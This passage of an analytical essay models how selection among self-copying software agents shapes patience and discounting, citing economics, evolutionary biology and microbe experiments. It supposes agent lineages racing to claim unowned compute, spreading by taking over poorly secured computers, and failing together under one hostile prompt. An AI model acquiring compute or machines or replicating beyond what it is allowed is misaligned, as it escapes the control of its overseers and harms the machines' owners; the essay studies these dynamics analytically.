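
Another of Hanson's posts, *Long Views Are Competitive*, explains why small disadvantages matter more over longer periods. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the next year but is much less likely to stay profitable for decades. The same is true of a fortune that grows slightly more slowly than others. Hanson concludes that people who care about the distant future should think more about competition and less about what they want to happen.

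If long views are so successful, we would expect them to dominate already. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* offers three explanations for why they do not. Hanson's main evidence that the future is neglected is that returns exceed growth.

One possible explanation is that genes still control culture, so organisations run by people discount the future by about a factor of two per generation, as parents do in Rogers's model. Another is that people are bad at making long-term plans, so successful groups have learned not to trust such plans or let anyone accumulate resources that others could steal. As evidence of bad planning, Hanson notes that projects costing over a billion dollars, which make up 8 percent of global production, usually run late, go over budget and cost more than they are worth.

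He favours a third explanation, that cultures learn slowly. They have found ways to invest in the distant future in a few areas, such as spreading a religion, but have not found a general method. If he is right, software could change this quickly. An exact copy shares all its parent's code, and a lineage could own assets without relying on a series of human managers.

Patient organisations may also not have had enough time to become dominant. Suppose returns are 5 percent a year and the world economy grows by 3 percent. An organisation that starts with a millionth of the world's wealth and reinvests everything would need about 650 years to own half of it, even if its own saving never lowered returns. Few organisations have lasted that long, let alone saved all their income, so the absence of very wealthy, patient organisations is only weak evidence against Hanson's prediction. If returns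 exceeded growth by 20 percentage points instead of two, the same organisation would need only about 65 years.

### Spending later

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that agents who want things besides copies of themselves need not lose to agents who want only copies, provided they are patient. Buying anything else slows an agent's growth, but a patient agent can buy it later. He imagined two civilisations that start to colonise the universe at about the same time. One wants only to expand as fast as possible, and the other wants to fill the universe with people leading happy lives. The second can expand almost as fast as the first until it reaches the most distant galaxies it can, and only then start creating happy people.

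Having a goal besides expansion would barely slow a self-copying space probe. The probe would already need a huge amount of data to navigate and build new probes, and instructions for what to do at the end would add very little. Shulman suggested that they might slow the probe by a trillionth. It would then be a hundredth of a light-year behind by the time probes with no other goal had travelled ten billion light-years. Over an unlimited distance the gap would eventually matter, but the expansion of the universe leaves only a finite number of galaxies within reach.

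The same reasoning applies to agents competing for hardware. A lineage that wants star catalogues could reinvest all its compute until there was nothing left to buy, then start making catalogues. If it instead spent 1 percent of its wealth on catalogues every year, after a century it would have 63 percent less than if it had reinvested everything. If the lineage has no pure time preference, waiting is no worse by its own values. But if growth never ended, it might never make a catalogue.

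In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano uses a similar argument to predict that altruistic values will become more influential. The agents who care most about the future have the most reason to save, raise children and shape institutions, so they influence the next generation more. He concludes, "What natural selection selects for is patience." Self-interest has no similar advantage, because an agent with almost any long-term goal has reason to survive and gather resources first.

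*Why might the future be good?* gives two reasons why this has not happened among people. Animals, including humans, mostly act on drives with short-term goals instead of planning backward from a long-term one. People also cannot copy themselves accurately, so each generation starts with partly new values. A commenter on the post objected that machines with stable long-term goals might be too inefficient to compete with simpler designs. Christiano answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it first wins an irreversible victory.

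Even if patient agents win, their patience does not determine what they want. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) models three groups: people who care little about the distant future, people who care about it and share Christiano's values, and fanatics who also care about it. In one example, people who share Christiano's values start at 1 percent of the population and fanatics at 0.2 percent, but the fanatics spread 20 percent faster. The group with Christiano's values grows to just over 20 percent, then declines as the fanatics take over. Crawford doubts that any group would keep such an advantage permanently, but the example still shows that patience gives no advantage once all remaining competitors are patient.

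### Zero time preference and a high return on compute

An investor with no pure time preference can still turn down a large return, like the lineage that refused three copies in four weeks. If its reinvested compute triples every year, the investor should not lend 100 servers for a year unless it gets back at least 300. Its resource discount rate is the return on compute, about 1.10 a year.

This reconciles extreme patience with discounting at the growth rate. If every agent reinvests all its income, total wealth grows at the rate of return, so the return on compute equals the growth rate of compute. If each agent also needs a fixed amount of compute, the number of agents grows at the same rate. The winning lineage then has almost no pure time preference, but it discounts both compute and copies at the population growth rate, r. (Any risk that a reward will be lost while the lineage waits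 comes on top.)

If agents spend some of their income on other things, returns can stay above growth. In the em economy, investors with logarithmic utility required a return equal to pure time preference plus growth. More generally, an investor who wants its consumption to keep pace with the economy needs a return of

ρ + γg

where ρ is pure time preference, g is the economy's growth rate, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as the investor gets richer. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1. If γ were 2 and the economy grew by 3 percent a year, the required return would be 6 percent even with no pure time preference. Returns above growth therefore do not prove that investors discount the future for its own sake, as Hanson's evidence seems to suggest.

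The same formula helps to show who wins when resources are not bounded. Blume and Easley add a growth term to the survival index for traders whose γ is constant. Under the new index, if beliefs are accurate, the investor with the lowest ρ + γg wins. Without growth, this is the most patient investor, but when growth is fast, γ can matter far more than patience.

| Investor | Pure time preference (ρ) | γ | Return needed with no growth | Return needed if g is 1.10 a year |
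|---|---|---|---|---|
| More patient | 0.01 | 2 | 0.01 | 2.21 |
| Less patient | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.15 |

In the fast-growing economy, the less patient investor ends up with almost all the wealth. The more patient one expects to be so much richer later that it sees little reason to save now. Its consumption grows by about 77 percent a year, while the economy triples each year. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) likewise finds that the less risk-averse agent survives in a growing economy. Blume and Easley consider the term "risk aversion" misleading here, because γ has the same effect when there is no risk.

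Software agents might have a much lower γ than people. Most people value a second house less than the first, but a lineage that cares only about the number of its copies values its millionth copy as much as its first. Its γ is zero, so expecting to be richer later gives it no reason to spend early.

Fast growth can also hide differences in patience among such agents. Suppose two agents each want to make as many catalogues as possible, but one has a pure time preference of 1 percent a year and the other 50 percent. Tannira and Bettencourt's rule for waiting implies that both should reinvest everything while the return on compute is above 50 percent. If the return starts at 110 percent a year and halves every five years, the impatient agent should start making catalogues after about six years and the patient one after about 34. Until the impatient agent starts, both reinvest everything, so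 competition cannot favor either one.

### When beliefs are wrong

A patient agent can still lose if it predicts badly. Suppose the agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98 face a price of compute that has an even chance of rising each period, and the less patient agent knows these odds. If the more patient agent puts the chance at 55 percent and bets accordingly, it loses half its advantage, and its consumption relative to the other agent's doubles every 135 periods instead of every 68. If it puts the chance at 57 percent, it has almost no advantage left. At 60 percent, the less patient agent wins.

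Forecast accuracy matters more when agents bet often. If the discount factors are annual but the agents bet on the price every day, a forecast error of less than half a percentage point is enough to cancel the patient agent's advantage. The success of agents that trade often may therefore depend mostly on their forecasts.

Agents can learn from their mistakes, but how fast they learn affects which of them survive. Blume and Easley compare traders who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence. Among equally patient traders who can all learn the truth, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate learn faster and drive out the others. This advantage grows only with the logarithm of time, while an advantage in patience grows in proportion to time, so a more patient trader should eventually win even if it learns more slowly.

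The most patient agent may not win if it can never learn the truth. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) studies learning agents that compete in asset markets. If the true model is even slightly outside the set an agent considers possible, or if the agent makes small errors in updating its beliefs, its losses keep accumulating and it fails in the long run. Exact copying would pass such a flaw on to all of the agent's descendants.

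### When markets are incomplete

When markets are incomplete, accurate and patient investors can lose because they save too little. Blume and Easley give an example in which two equally patient traders have only one asset to invest in. One correctly expects it to double their money each period, while the other expects it to triple. Their preferences make them save more when they expect a higher return, so the optimist reinvests three-eighths of its wealth each period, while the accurate trader reinvests only a quarter. If they start with equal shares at date one, the accurate trader has 2.5 percent of their combined wealth by date ten.

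The optimist wins because the two traders cannot bet on whether the asset will double or triple in value. If they could, the optimist would vanish. The result also depends on their γ of one-half. With logarithmic utility, they would save the same fraction whatever return they expected, and with a γ of 2, the optimist would save less than the accurate trader.

Blume and Easley also report an example by Beker and Chattopadhyay in which traders can hold only money and one risky asset, and a patient trader with accurate beliefs is still driven out of the market. Agents that invest in compute may face similar limits, because they cannot easily bet against a private data centre or insure against a new chip making their hardware obsolete. In such markets, overconfident agents that keep buying hardware could outgrow patient agents that judge the returns correctly.

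Investors may not all have access to the same returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century* points out that much of the wealth from AI is growing in private markets that only large and sophisticated investors can enter. If an investor has logarithmic utility, its wealth grows at its rate of return minus its rate of pure time preference. An investor that earns 30 percent a year and has a pure time preference of 5 percent therefore grows its wealth at 25 percent, while a more patient one that earns 20 percent and has a pure time preference of 1 percent grows its wealth at only 19 percent. An agent with good access to cheap chips could earn high enough returns to outgrow more patient agents, even if it is fairly impatient.

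### Newcomers and taxes

The most patient agents may also fail to own everything if new agents keep arriving. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) studies an economy in which newcomers live forever but start with nothing. The most patient agents own all the capital in some cases, but less patient agents keep some of it in others.

Newcomers can prevent the most patient agents from ending up with all the wealth because they keep average wealth from rising as fast as individual wealth. Suppose the number of agents grows by 5 percent a year, all of them have logarithmic utility, and their pure time preferences are either 1 percent or 2 percent. At an interest rate of 4 percent, the wealth of an existing agent grows by 3 percent a year if it is the more patient type and by 2 percent if it is the less patient type. Both get richer, but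 newcomers arrive fast enough to keep wealth per agent from growing, so the interest rate need not fall to the point where only the more patient agents save. A developer that kept releasing new agents with no assets could have the same effect. Copies that start with a share of their parent's wealth would not, because they belong to a lineage that is already saving.

Some taxes can also protect less patient agents. A flat tax of 2 percent a year on everyone's wealth would not, because it slows the growth of every fortune equally, much as random deletion slows every lineage equally, so the most patient still win. A progressive tax could stop them. In the example with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, an extra tax of about 1 percent a period on the richer agent would cancel its advantage. Bouché and Pakhnin find that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can also move their model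 economy to a state where less patient agents own capital.

Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) examines Trammell and Patel's argument that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The tax would have to be global because owners could otherwise move their capital to wherever taxes were lowest, and software can move more easily than most owners. A lineage could also divide its fortune among thousands of copies, each with too little wealth to be taxed at the higher rate. To prevent this, governments would have to tax the whole lineage as one owner, so they would need to know which agents are copies of which.

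## When does competition favour impatience?

Taxes take only part of what a patient agent saves, but if rivals can take all of it, competition can favour agents that use resources as fast as possible, even wastefully. Biologists and economists call this a tragedy of the commons. They have studied it in farmers, microbes and hypothetical space colonists, so applying their results to software is an extrapolation.

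Suppose two lineages share a data centre with 1,000 idle servers. A copy started today takes up 1.25 servers permanently. If a lineage first spends ten days making its code more compact, each copy needs only one server. Nobody can remove a copy that is already running.

| | Each lineage owns 500 servers | Anyone can use an idle server |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 500 copies each | 500 copies each |
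| Only one waits | 500 for the one that waits, 400 for the other | None for the one that waits, 800 for the other |
| Neither waits | 400 copies each | 400 copies each |

A lineage that owns its servers always gets 25 percent more copies by waiting than by hurrying. If the lineages don't own their servers, one that waits gets nothing when the other hurries, so selection favours hurrying, even though the data centre ends up with 800 copies instead of 1,000.

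Weak ownership can also favour impatience. Waiting is worthwhile only if an idle server has at least an 80 percent chance of still being free after ten days. If each rival has a 0.2 percent chance per day of taking any given server, a lineage should wait if it has ten rivals, but not if it has twenty. A lineage can guard against the deletion of one member by letting another collect, but this doesn't help if a rival has taken the server.

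Unowned compute raises the resource discount rate, so even a lineage with no pure time preference would hurry to claim it. But unowned compute gives no advantage to an agent that cares less about the future. The same lineage should still wait before filling servers it owns. Selection would produce agents that hurry everywhere only if they couldn't tell the two situations apart, or if a single inherited habit governed both.

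A lineage that could reserve idle servers would not need to hurry either, because it could claim them on the first day and fill them on the tenth. The waste comes from the rule that only a running copy can hold a server.

### The Farmer-Sheriff game

Caring less about the future can itself be an advantage when others make threats. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a game between two populations, Farmers and Sheriffs. Each player starts with one bushel of wheat and may meet a member of either population at random.

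A Farmer can plant some of its wheat to grow more. A Sheriff who meets a Farmer can spend wheat on the means to punish, then demand a payment. If the Farmer refuses, the Sheriff destroys some of the Farmer's wealth one period after the payment was due. The meeting also gives the Farmer a bonus, g, which represents services such as protection.

A Farmer who plants k bushels produces Ak^α, where α is between 0 and 1, so each extra bushel adds less than the last. A Sheriff who spends k bushels on punishment can destroy ABk^α, where B is greater than 1 because destroying is easier than producing. The punishment comes a period after the payment, so a Farmer with discount factor δ will pay at most δ times the damage. The Sheriff can see how patient the Farmer is and demands exactly that maximum.

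Patience affects what the players choose, but their fitness is the total wheat they consume, regardless of when they consume it. Suppose that A = 1, B = 1.5, α = 1/2 and g = 1, and that Sheriffs do not discount.

| Bushels | Patient Farmer (δ = 1) | Impatient Farmer (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Total consumed without a Sheriff | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Sheriff's demand | 1.13 | 0.28 |
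| Total consumed after meeting a Sheriff | 1.13 | 1.91 |

The impatient Farmer plants too little and loses 0.06 bushels as a result. But it gives a later punishment only half as much weight as a patient Farmer does, so a Sheriff has less reason to invest in punishing it and demands only a quarter as much from it. With these numbers, impatient Farmers do better on average if Sheriffs make up more than about 7 percent of the population. Below that, patient Farmers do better because their extra harvest outweighs the Sheriffs' larger demands.

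Levine and colleagues find a single stable mix of the two populations when Farmers can have any discount factor and the bonus is large enough. This result relies on an approximation that treats Farmers as close to their average type. In the example, about 91 percent of the population would be Farmers, with a discount factor of about 0.72 per period. Sheriffs evolve towards complete patience because patient Sheriffs invest more in punishment and collect more.

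This is the opposite of what would produce the most wheat. Anything spent on punishment is wasted, so the population as a whole would do best if Farmers were completely patient and Sheriffs cared nothing about the future.

Among software agents, a Sheriff might be a landlord who threatens to cut off an agent's compute, or a rival that threatens to attack it. Impatience would help a Farmer only if the Sheriff could tell that the Farmer was impatient. Otherwise the Sheriff would make the same demand of everyone, and patient Farmers would do at least as well as impatient ones. Levine and colleagues suggest that a Sheriff could infer a Farmer's patience from how its parent behaved. This would be easier with exact copies, because the Sheriff could learn how a whole lineage behaves from one agent's record.

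Impatience is a wasteful way to resist threats, though. Suppose a patient Farmer also refused every demand, and Sheriffs knew it. Sheriffs would then gain nothing by investing in punishment. This Farmer would consume 2.25 bushels after meeting a Sheriff, compared with the impatient Farmer's 1.91, and would lose nothing when it farmed undisturbed.

The model has no such Farmers, because its players differ only in how much they discount. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this matters. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that stable outcomes must be efficient if preferences are visible and every possible preference is present. An agent that let others inspect its code might be able to prove that it would never give in to threats. If so, selection should favour it over an impatient agent.

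### A race between the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a different contest, in which colonists race to claim unowned resources. They spread from star to star by launching seeds that can start new colonies. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so each system belongs to whoever lands first.

Over many generations, only colonists with the highest sustainable average speed remain at the frontier. That speed depends on how long they spend building up each colony as well as on how fast they fly. They can sustain it only if each colony lands at least one seed successfully, on average. Hanson shows that at a stable frontier this average is exactly one. If a colony averaged two successes, it could have launched earlier or aimed farther, and its descendants would have pulled ahead.

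Suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light and half of the remaining seeds fail every 10 light-years. The table shows three strategies, each of which sends seeds to the greatest distance at which the expected number of successes is still one.

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Distance in light-years | Flight time in years | Average speed, as a share of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
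| 50 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 16 | 40 | 80 | 22% |
| 400 | 256 | 80 | 160 | 14% |

After 100,000 years, colonists who wait 100 years before each launch would be about 22,000 light-years from home, while the group that launches sooner and the group that launches later would each have covered only about 14,000. Hanson finds that if seeds fail at a constant rate per light-year, frontier colonists do not launch until growth at their colony has begun to slow.

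The race is still wasteful, since 15 of every 16 seeds fail under the winning strategy. Colonists would also value sturdier seeds highly. In Hanson's model, a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

These colonists discount a reward that arrives where the frontier has already passed, but they have what Hanson calls infinite patience for investments whose returns keep up with the frontier. Research that will help frontier colonies in 1,000 years could therefore be worth as much to them as research that helps frontier colonies now. This fits the rule of discounting at the population growth rate, r, because a colony at the very front leaves one successor on average, so r is zero there.

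Colonists who fall behind inherit the same preferences, so they hurry to catch up instead of developing the places they have reached. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. He mentions that slower colonists with different preferences might come later and use what the first wave left behind, but he does not model this in detail.

Software could face a similar frontier if agents spread by taking over poorly secured computers. Agents that moved on quickly would reach the most new machines, even if they used each one badly. But agents that stayed and closed the security holes might keep their machines much longer. Unlike Hanson's empty star systems, most computers have owners who would try to get them back.

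Selection in Hanson's model requires many generations. *Space races* argues that if colonists can travel very long distances in one trip, they would pass through few generations and use only limited resources to expand, so competition among them might lead to different strategies. Even in a long race, Shulman's patient colonisers would lose little by putting off their other goals until the end.

### Fast and efficient microbes

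Researchers can use microbes to test whether shared resources favour fast, wasteful use. Baker's yeast can get energy from sugar by fermentation or respiration. Both produce ATP, which carries energy within the cell. *Food environments select microorganisms based on selfish energetic behavior* states that fermentation produces 2 molecules of ATP per molecule of glucose and respiration produces 32. The paper describes fermentation as selfish because it uses up glucose quickly and leaves less for others.

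Suppose a fermenting cell uses 20 molecules of glucose in the time a respiring cell uses one. The fermenting cell gets 40 molecules of ATP and the respiring cell gets 32, so the fermenting cell has 25 percent more energy for growth in that time. If they share the glucose, the fermenting cell gains from its speed, and both suffer when the glucose runs out. If each has its own supply, the respiring cell eventually gets 16 times as much energy from the same amount of glucose.

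In simple evolutionary models described in the review *The tragedy of the commons in microbial populations*, average fitness is highest if every cell uses resources efficiently, but each cell reproduces fastest by using them as quickly as it can. In *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001) used simulations and biochemical observations to argue that slow, efficient use can evolve in spatially structured populations. They also suggested that the high yield of respiration may have helped single cells evolve into simple multicellular organisms.

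In *Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast*, MacLean and Gudelj (2006) grew two competing strains that differed genetically only in how they used glucose, one more wastefully than the other. Depending on how the environment varied in space and time, either both strains survived or one drove out the other, so sharing a resource did not guarantee that the wasteful strain would take over.

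Separating microbes can have the same effect as giving each lineage its own 500 servers. According to *Metabolic enzyme cost explains variable trade-offs between microbial growth rate and yield*, selection favours fast growth in well-mixed environments with plenty of food. In an isolated place with limited food, a cell's success depends on how many offspring it can produce from that food.

Speed is not always wasteful, however. *"Ant" and "Grasshopper" Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports a correlation of −0.74 between how fast yeast used glucose and how much yeast grew from it in two media with limited glucose, but no trade-off when the analysis also included a medium rich in glucose. In the server example, a lineage that could make its code compact immediately would not have to choose between speed and efficiency.

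### Migration and restraint

Experiments with phages, viruses that infect bacteria, come closer to testing the effect of waiting. A phage that spreads slowly lets the bacteria multiply first and can have more offspring in the end. But *Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene* explains that if phages mix freely, a faster phage will use up the bacteria before the slow one benefits.

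In *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010) kept the phage T4 and its host, the bacterium *E. coli*, in a set of separate populations and varied how the phages could move between them. When migration was spatially restricted, selection favoured phages that were less infectious and less harmful. When it was unrestricted, selection favoured phages that entered and left their hosts quickly. These phages competed better but produced fewer offspring, because they soon wiped out the local bacteria.

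Eshelman and colleagues traced the fast strategy to mutations at a single place in the phage's genome, so a small inherited change can be enough to undo restraint. A minor change to an agent's code could do the same if it made the agent claim idle compute sooner.

Restricted movement favours restraint because aggressive parasites use up the hosts around them. The review *The adaptive evolution of virulence* calls this self-shading. Infected hosts end up surrounded by other infected hosts, so the parasite has nowhere to spread. Parasites that do less harm tend to have healthy hosts nearby.

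Separation alone may not be enough. In *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, Nahum, Harding and Kerr used three strains of *E. coli*: a toxin producer, a sensitive strain and a resistant strain. The producer killed the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrew the producer.

The researchers grew the bacteria in plates with 96 small wells. Every 12 hours they diluted each well into fresh food and moved some bacteria between wells. In one treatment, all three strains were present and bacteria could move only to neighbouring wells. In another, they could move to any well. In the last, the resistant strain lived alone and could move only to neighbouring wells.

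At the end of the experiment, Nahum and colleagues tested the evolved resistant bacteria against their common ancestor. Those from the treatment with all three strains and local migration were the weakest competitors, which suggests that they had evolved slower growth. Resistant bacteria that had lived alone became stronger competitors, even though they also migrated only locally.

The difference arises because fast growth can backfire when the other strains are nearby. A fast resistant strain displaces more toxin producers, which allows the sensitive strain to spread and displace the resistant one. When migration is local, the resistant bacteria that get displaced are the fast growers themselves. In a computer simulation of the experiment, restraint weakened when Nahum and colleagues shuffled the wells that contained only resistant bacteria.

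Separate data centres would therefore not necessarily make agents more patient. They would do so only if an agent that wasted its own data centre's resources lost something, such as room for later copies. An agent that can move on whenever it has used up one data centre avoids most of that loss.

Leggett, Wild and colleagues, however, argue in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* that spatial structure selects for lower transmission, which a parasite can sometimes achieve by exploiting its host quickly. The stage of an epidemic also matters, even when populations mix freely. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* describes earlier experiments with another phage in which selection favoured harmful strains early in an epidemic, while uninfected bacteria were plentiful, and strains that stayed dormant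 inside their hosts as infection became common. Similarly, competition for idle servers might favour haste most strongly while many are still unclaimed.

### Property and bargaining

These experiments show that selection can produce either haste or restraint in organisms that don't plan. They are most relevant to agents that copy themselves out of habit. They are weaker evidence about agents with foresight, because microbes can't negotiate, sign contracts or plan ahead to protect a resource.

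Capable agents could create ownership where none existed. In the server example, a lineage with 500 servers gets 500 copies if it waits and 400 if it hurries. It could therefore use up to 100 servers to guard the rest and still get at least 400 copies. If guarding took more than 100, it would do better to hurry. Patience would then depend on whether defending compute took fewer resources than stealing it.

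Agents could also agree to wait. Suppose 1,000 new servers become available every month and two lineages agree to make their code compact before using the servers. Each gets 500 copies a month while both keep the agreement. If one breaks it, it gets 800 copies in the first month, but the other never trusts it again, so each gets only 400 a month from then on.

Breaking the agreement gains 300 copies now and loses 100 in every later month. Keeping it is better if the lineage's discount factor is above 0.75 a month. A patient lineage is thus a more reliable partner because it cares about what others will do to it later, which is also why a patient Farmer is easier to threaten.

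A lineage with no pure time preference might still break the agreement if the population were growing fast enough. If the number of agents doubled every month, as in *The Age of Em*, selection would favour a discount factor of 0.5 a month for copies, and breaking the agreement would be better. If the number only tripled every year, the discount factor would be about 0.91 a month and keeping the agreement would be better. (Both cases assume that the number of new servers stays at 1,000. If it grew with the population, agreements would be easier to keep.)

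An agent's patience could raise or lower its share of the gains. Levine and colleagues note that in standard bargaining theory, the patient side does better because it can wait for a good offer. They also describe a model of the oil cartel OPEC in which impatient members must receive a larger share or they would break the agreement. If agents bargain as in the OPEC model, a lineage could gain by seeming less patient than it is.

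An agreement also has to cover everyone who can reach the servers. Hanson (2008) thinks our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, and points out that competitors in nature coordinate only locally. Two lineages can watch each other fairly easily, but if a third can arrive at any time and fill all 1,000 servers while they wait, both would do better to hurry unless they can keep it out.

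## What do shared failures and unknown risks do to the rate?

A lineage that keeps every rival off its servers can still lose all its members at once, because exact copies share the same flaws. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one hostile prompt can make every agent built on the same language model fail together, so running several of them protects less than it seems to.

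A government can also stop every copy. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), Anthropic responded that it would have to disable both models for all customers. It planned to start restoring access on July 1, after the government lifted the restrictions. These models were not copying themselves, and the order paused them rather than deleting them, but running more copies would not have kept them available.

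Aggregate risk strikes many members of a population at once. Biologists and economists have worked out how it affects people and animals, and the calculations about software here are extrapolations from their work.

### Why shared risk slows growth

Suppose a population doubles in good periods and halves in bad ones, and the two are equally likely. If different parts of the population have their good and bad periods independently, half of it doubles each period while the other half is halved, so the total grows by 25 percent a period and is about nine times as large after ten periods. If the whole population has its good and bad periods at the same time, five of each return it to its original size.

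Independent risks average out across the population, so it grows by a factor of 1.25, the arithmetic mean of 2 and ½. When the risk is shared, the growth factor is the geometric mean, √(2 × ½) = 1, so the population does not grow in the long run. Robson and Samuelson prove that if shocks to survival are independent from one period to the next, sharing them across the population never raises long-run growth and almost always lowers it.

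The expected population size is the same in both cases. But under shared risk it stays high only because of a small chance that the population becomes enormous, as *Impatience and aggregate risk* (Collins, 2013) explains with a similar example.

Sudden shared losses matter more than gradual ones. Suppose all agents copy themselves at 0.10 a day, and their deletion hazard is zero half the time and 0.08 a day the other half. Their growth rate switches between 0.10 and 0.02 and averages 0.06, the same as with a steady hazard of 0.04. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, find that selection favours the same attitude to shared and independent variation in birth and death rates, but more caution about shared disasters that cut the population instantly.

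Agents that have to learn before they can copy themselves are an exception. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, show that with a delay before reproduction, shared swings in the birth rate again reduce long-run population growth.

### A disaster in one period out of ten

Suppose every agent makes one copy each period, so the population doubles, but each period also has a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that only 1 in 1,024 agents survives. One disaster undoes exactly ten doublings, so the long-run growth rate is

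ln 2 − 0.1 × ln 1,024 = 0

On average, about 10 percent of agents die each period, a mean death rate of about 0.105. Adding growth and mean mortality would give a discount rate of 0.105, at which an agent would give up one copy now for 1.11 copies next period. But selection favours a rate of ln 2, or 0.693, at which the agent should require two copies next period for each copy it gives up now.

The disaster does not affect this choice because it harms a copy made today as much as it harms an agent that waits. Without a disaster, a copy made today becomes two agents by next period. With one, it becomes 2/1,024 of an agent on average, but the expected number of copies gained by waiting falls by the same factor. One copy now is therefore worth two later in either case. Ordinary mortality cancels out of the discount rate for the same reason.

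Suppose the members of one patient lineage each skip a copy in every other period and make 1.5 extra copies in the next. Without a disaster, they multiply by 3.5 over two periods, while everyone else multiplies by 4. Disasters shrink both groups equally, so the patient lineage halves relative to the others about every ten periods, even though the population as a whole is not growing.

Robson and Samuelson prove that when shocks affect survival equally at all ages, sharing the risk lowers growth but leaves the discount rate unchanged. The discount rate therefore exceeds growth plus mean mortality. If the risk in this example were independent for each agent, the population would grow by 80 percent a period, a continuous rate of 0.588. Adding mean mortality of 0.105 gives a discount rate of 0.693. When the risk is shared, growth falls to zero but the discount rate remains 0.693.

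The apparent size of this gap depends on how one averages the deaths. A disaster that leaves 1 agent in 1,024 alive is equivalent to a hazard of 6.93 lasting one period. Averaged over ten periods, the hazard is 0.693, and adding it to zero long-run growth gives the right discount rate. An operator who looked only at a quiet stretch would also get the right rate, since growth would be 0.693 and deletions zero. The error comes from adding long-run growth to the share of agents that die in an average period.

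Such a population grows for long periods and then drops suddenly. Robson and Samuelson suggest that human populations may have followed this pattern. Hunter-gatherer populations today often grow by more than 2 percent a year, although long-run human growth must have been near zero. At 2 percent a year, a population multiplies about 7.4 times in a century, so one crash per century that left about 14 percent of people alive would cancel the growth. The selected discount rate would still include the 2 percent, which would narrow the gap between predicted and measured human impatience.

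A long record of zero average growth would not be evidence that agents are patient. If a security failure destroyed nearly all of them every year and the survivors then copied themselves freely, selection would favour as much impatience as it would if the population grew without interruption.

Shocks that affect some ages more than others can change this result. Robson and Samuelson find that if the shocks to different ages are equally variable but not perfectly correlated, the discount rate is somewhat lower and falls with age. In their simplest example, this happens because reproductive value declines with age, so the effect would probably not appear in agents that do not age. If the shocks instead affect newborns differently depending on their parents' age, the discount rate rises with age.

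### When nobody knows the hazard

An agent may not know how likely it is to lose a reward. Suppose an operator has promised it some compute, and the agent thinks the daily chance of cancellation is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.07. The average is 0.04, so at first the agent should discount the promise at 0.04 a day. But the promise has a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 days if the daily chance of cancellation is 0.01, and less than a 0.1 percent chance if it is 0.07. If the promise does last that long, the daily chance is almost certainly 0.01, so the agent should discount the following day at only about 0.01.

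In 1998 Sozou used this idea to explain hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the delay gets longer. As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains, a known, constant hazard produces a constant discount rate, while averaging over possible hazards gives something close to a hyperbola. Tannira and Bettencourt derive a general version by assuming that the possible hazards follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. The discount rate at a delay of t is then

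h/(1 + ht/n)

where h is the average hazard and n measures how certain the agent is about it. A very large n gives a constant rate, and an n of 1 gives the hyperbola that psychologists often use. The table shows the daily discount rate for an average hazard of 0.04.

| Delay in days | Known hazard | Some uncertainty (n = 4) | Great uncertainty (n = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
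| 25 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| 365 | 0.040 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

The decline comes entirely from what the agent does not know, so it applies even to an agent that never ages.

A declining discount rate can make an agent change its mind, but only if the agent fails to learn. Suppose the agent with the two possible hazards can have one copy on day 100 or 1.2 copies on day 110. On day 0 it should plan to wait for the 1.2 copies, since 1.11 would be enough to justify the extra ten days. If it has learned from the promise lasting 100 days, it will still want to wait on day 100. If it instead has a fixed habit of discounting the near future steeply, it will require 1.43 copies to wait, so it will take the single copy.

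Robson and Samuelson object that Sozou's model assumes evolution maximises total undiscounted consumption, when the analysis should start from population growth. Once growth is included, the decline in the discount rate can vanish. For example, if a population of software agents can grow freely, agents that copy themselves at a rate of 0.10 a day should discount copies at 0.10 a day, whether their deletion hazard is 0.01 or 0.07. They do not need to know the hazard to choose the right discount rate.

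Uncertainty about deletion matters again if agents can copy themselves only when compute is available. If compute grows at 0.01 a day, the population grows at the same rate, whatever the hazard of deletion. The discount rate then starts at 0.05 a day and falls to about 0.02 at a delay of 100 days. It never falls below the growth rate of compute, however long the delay.

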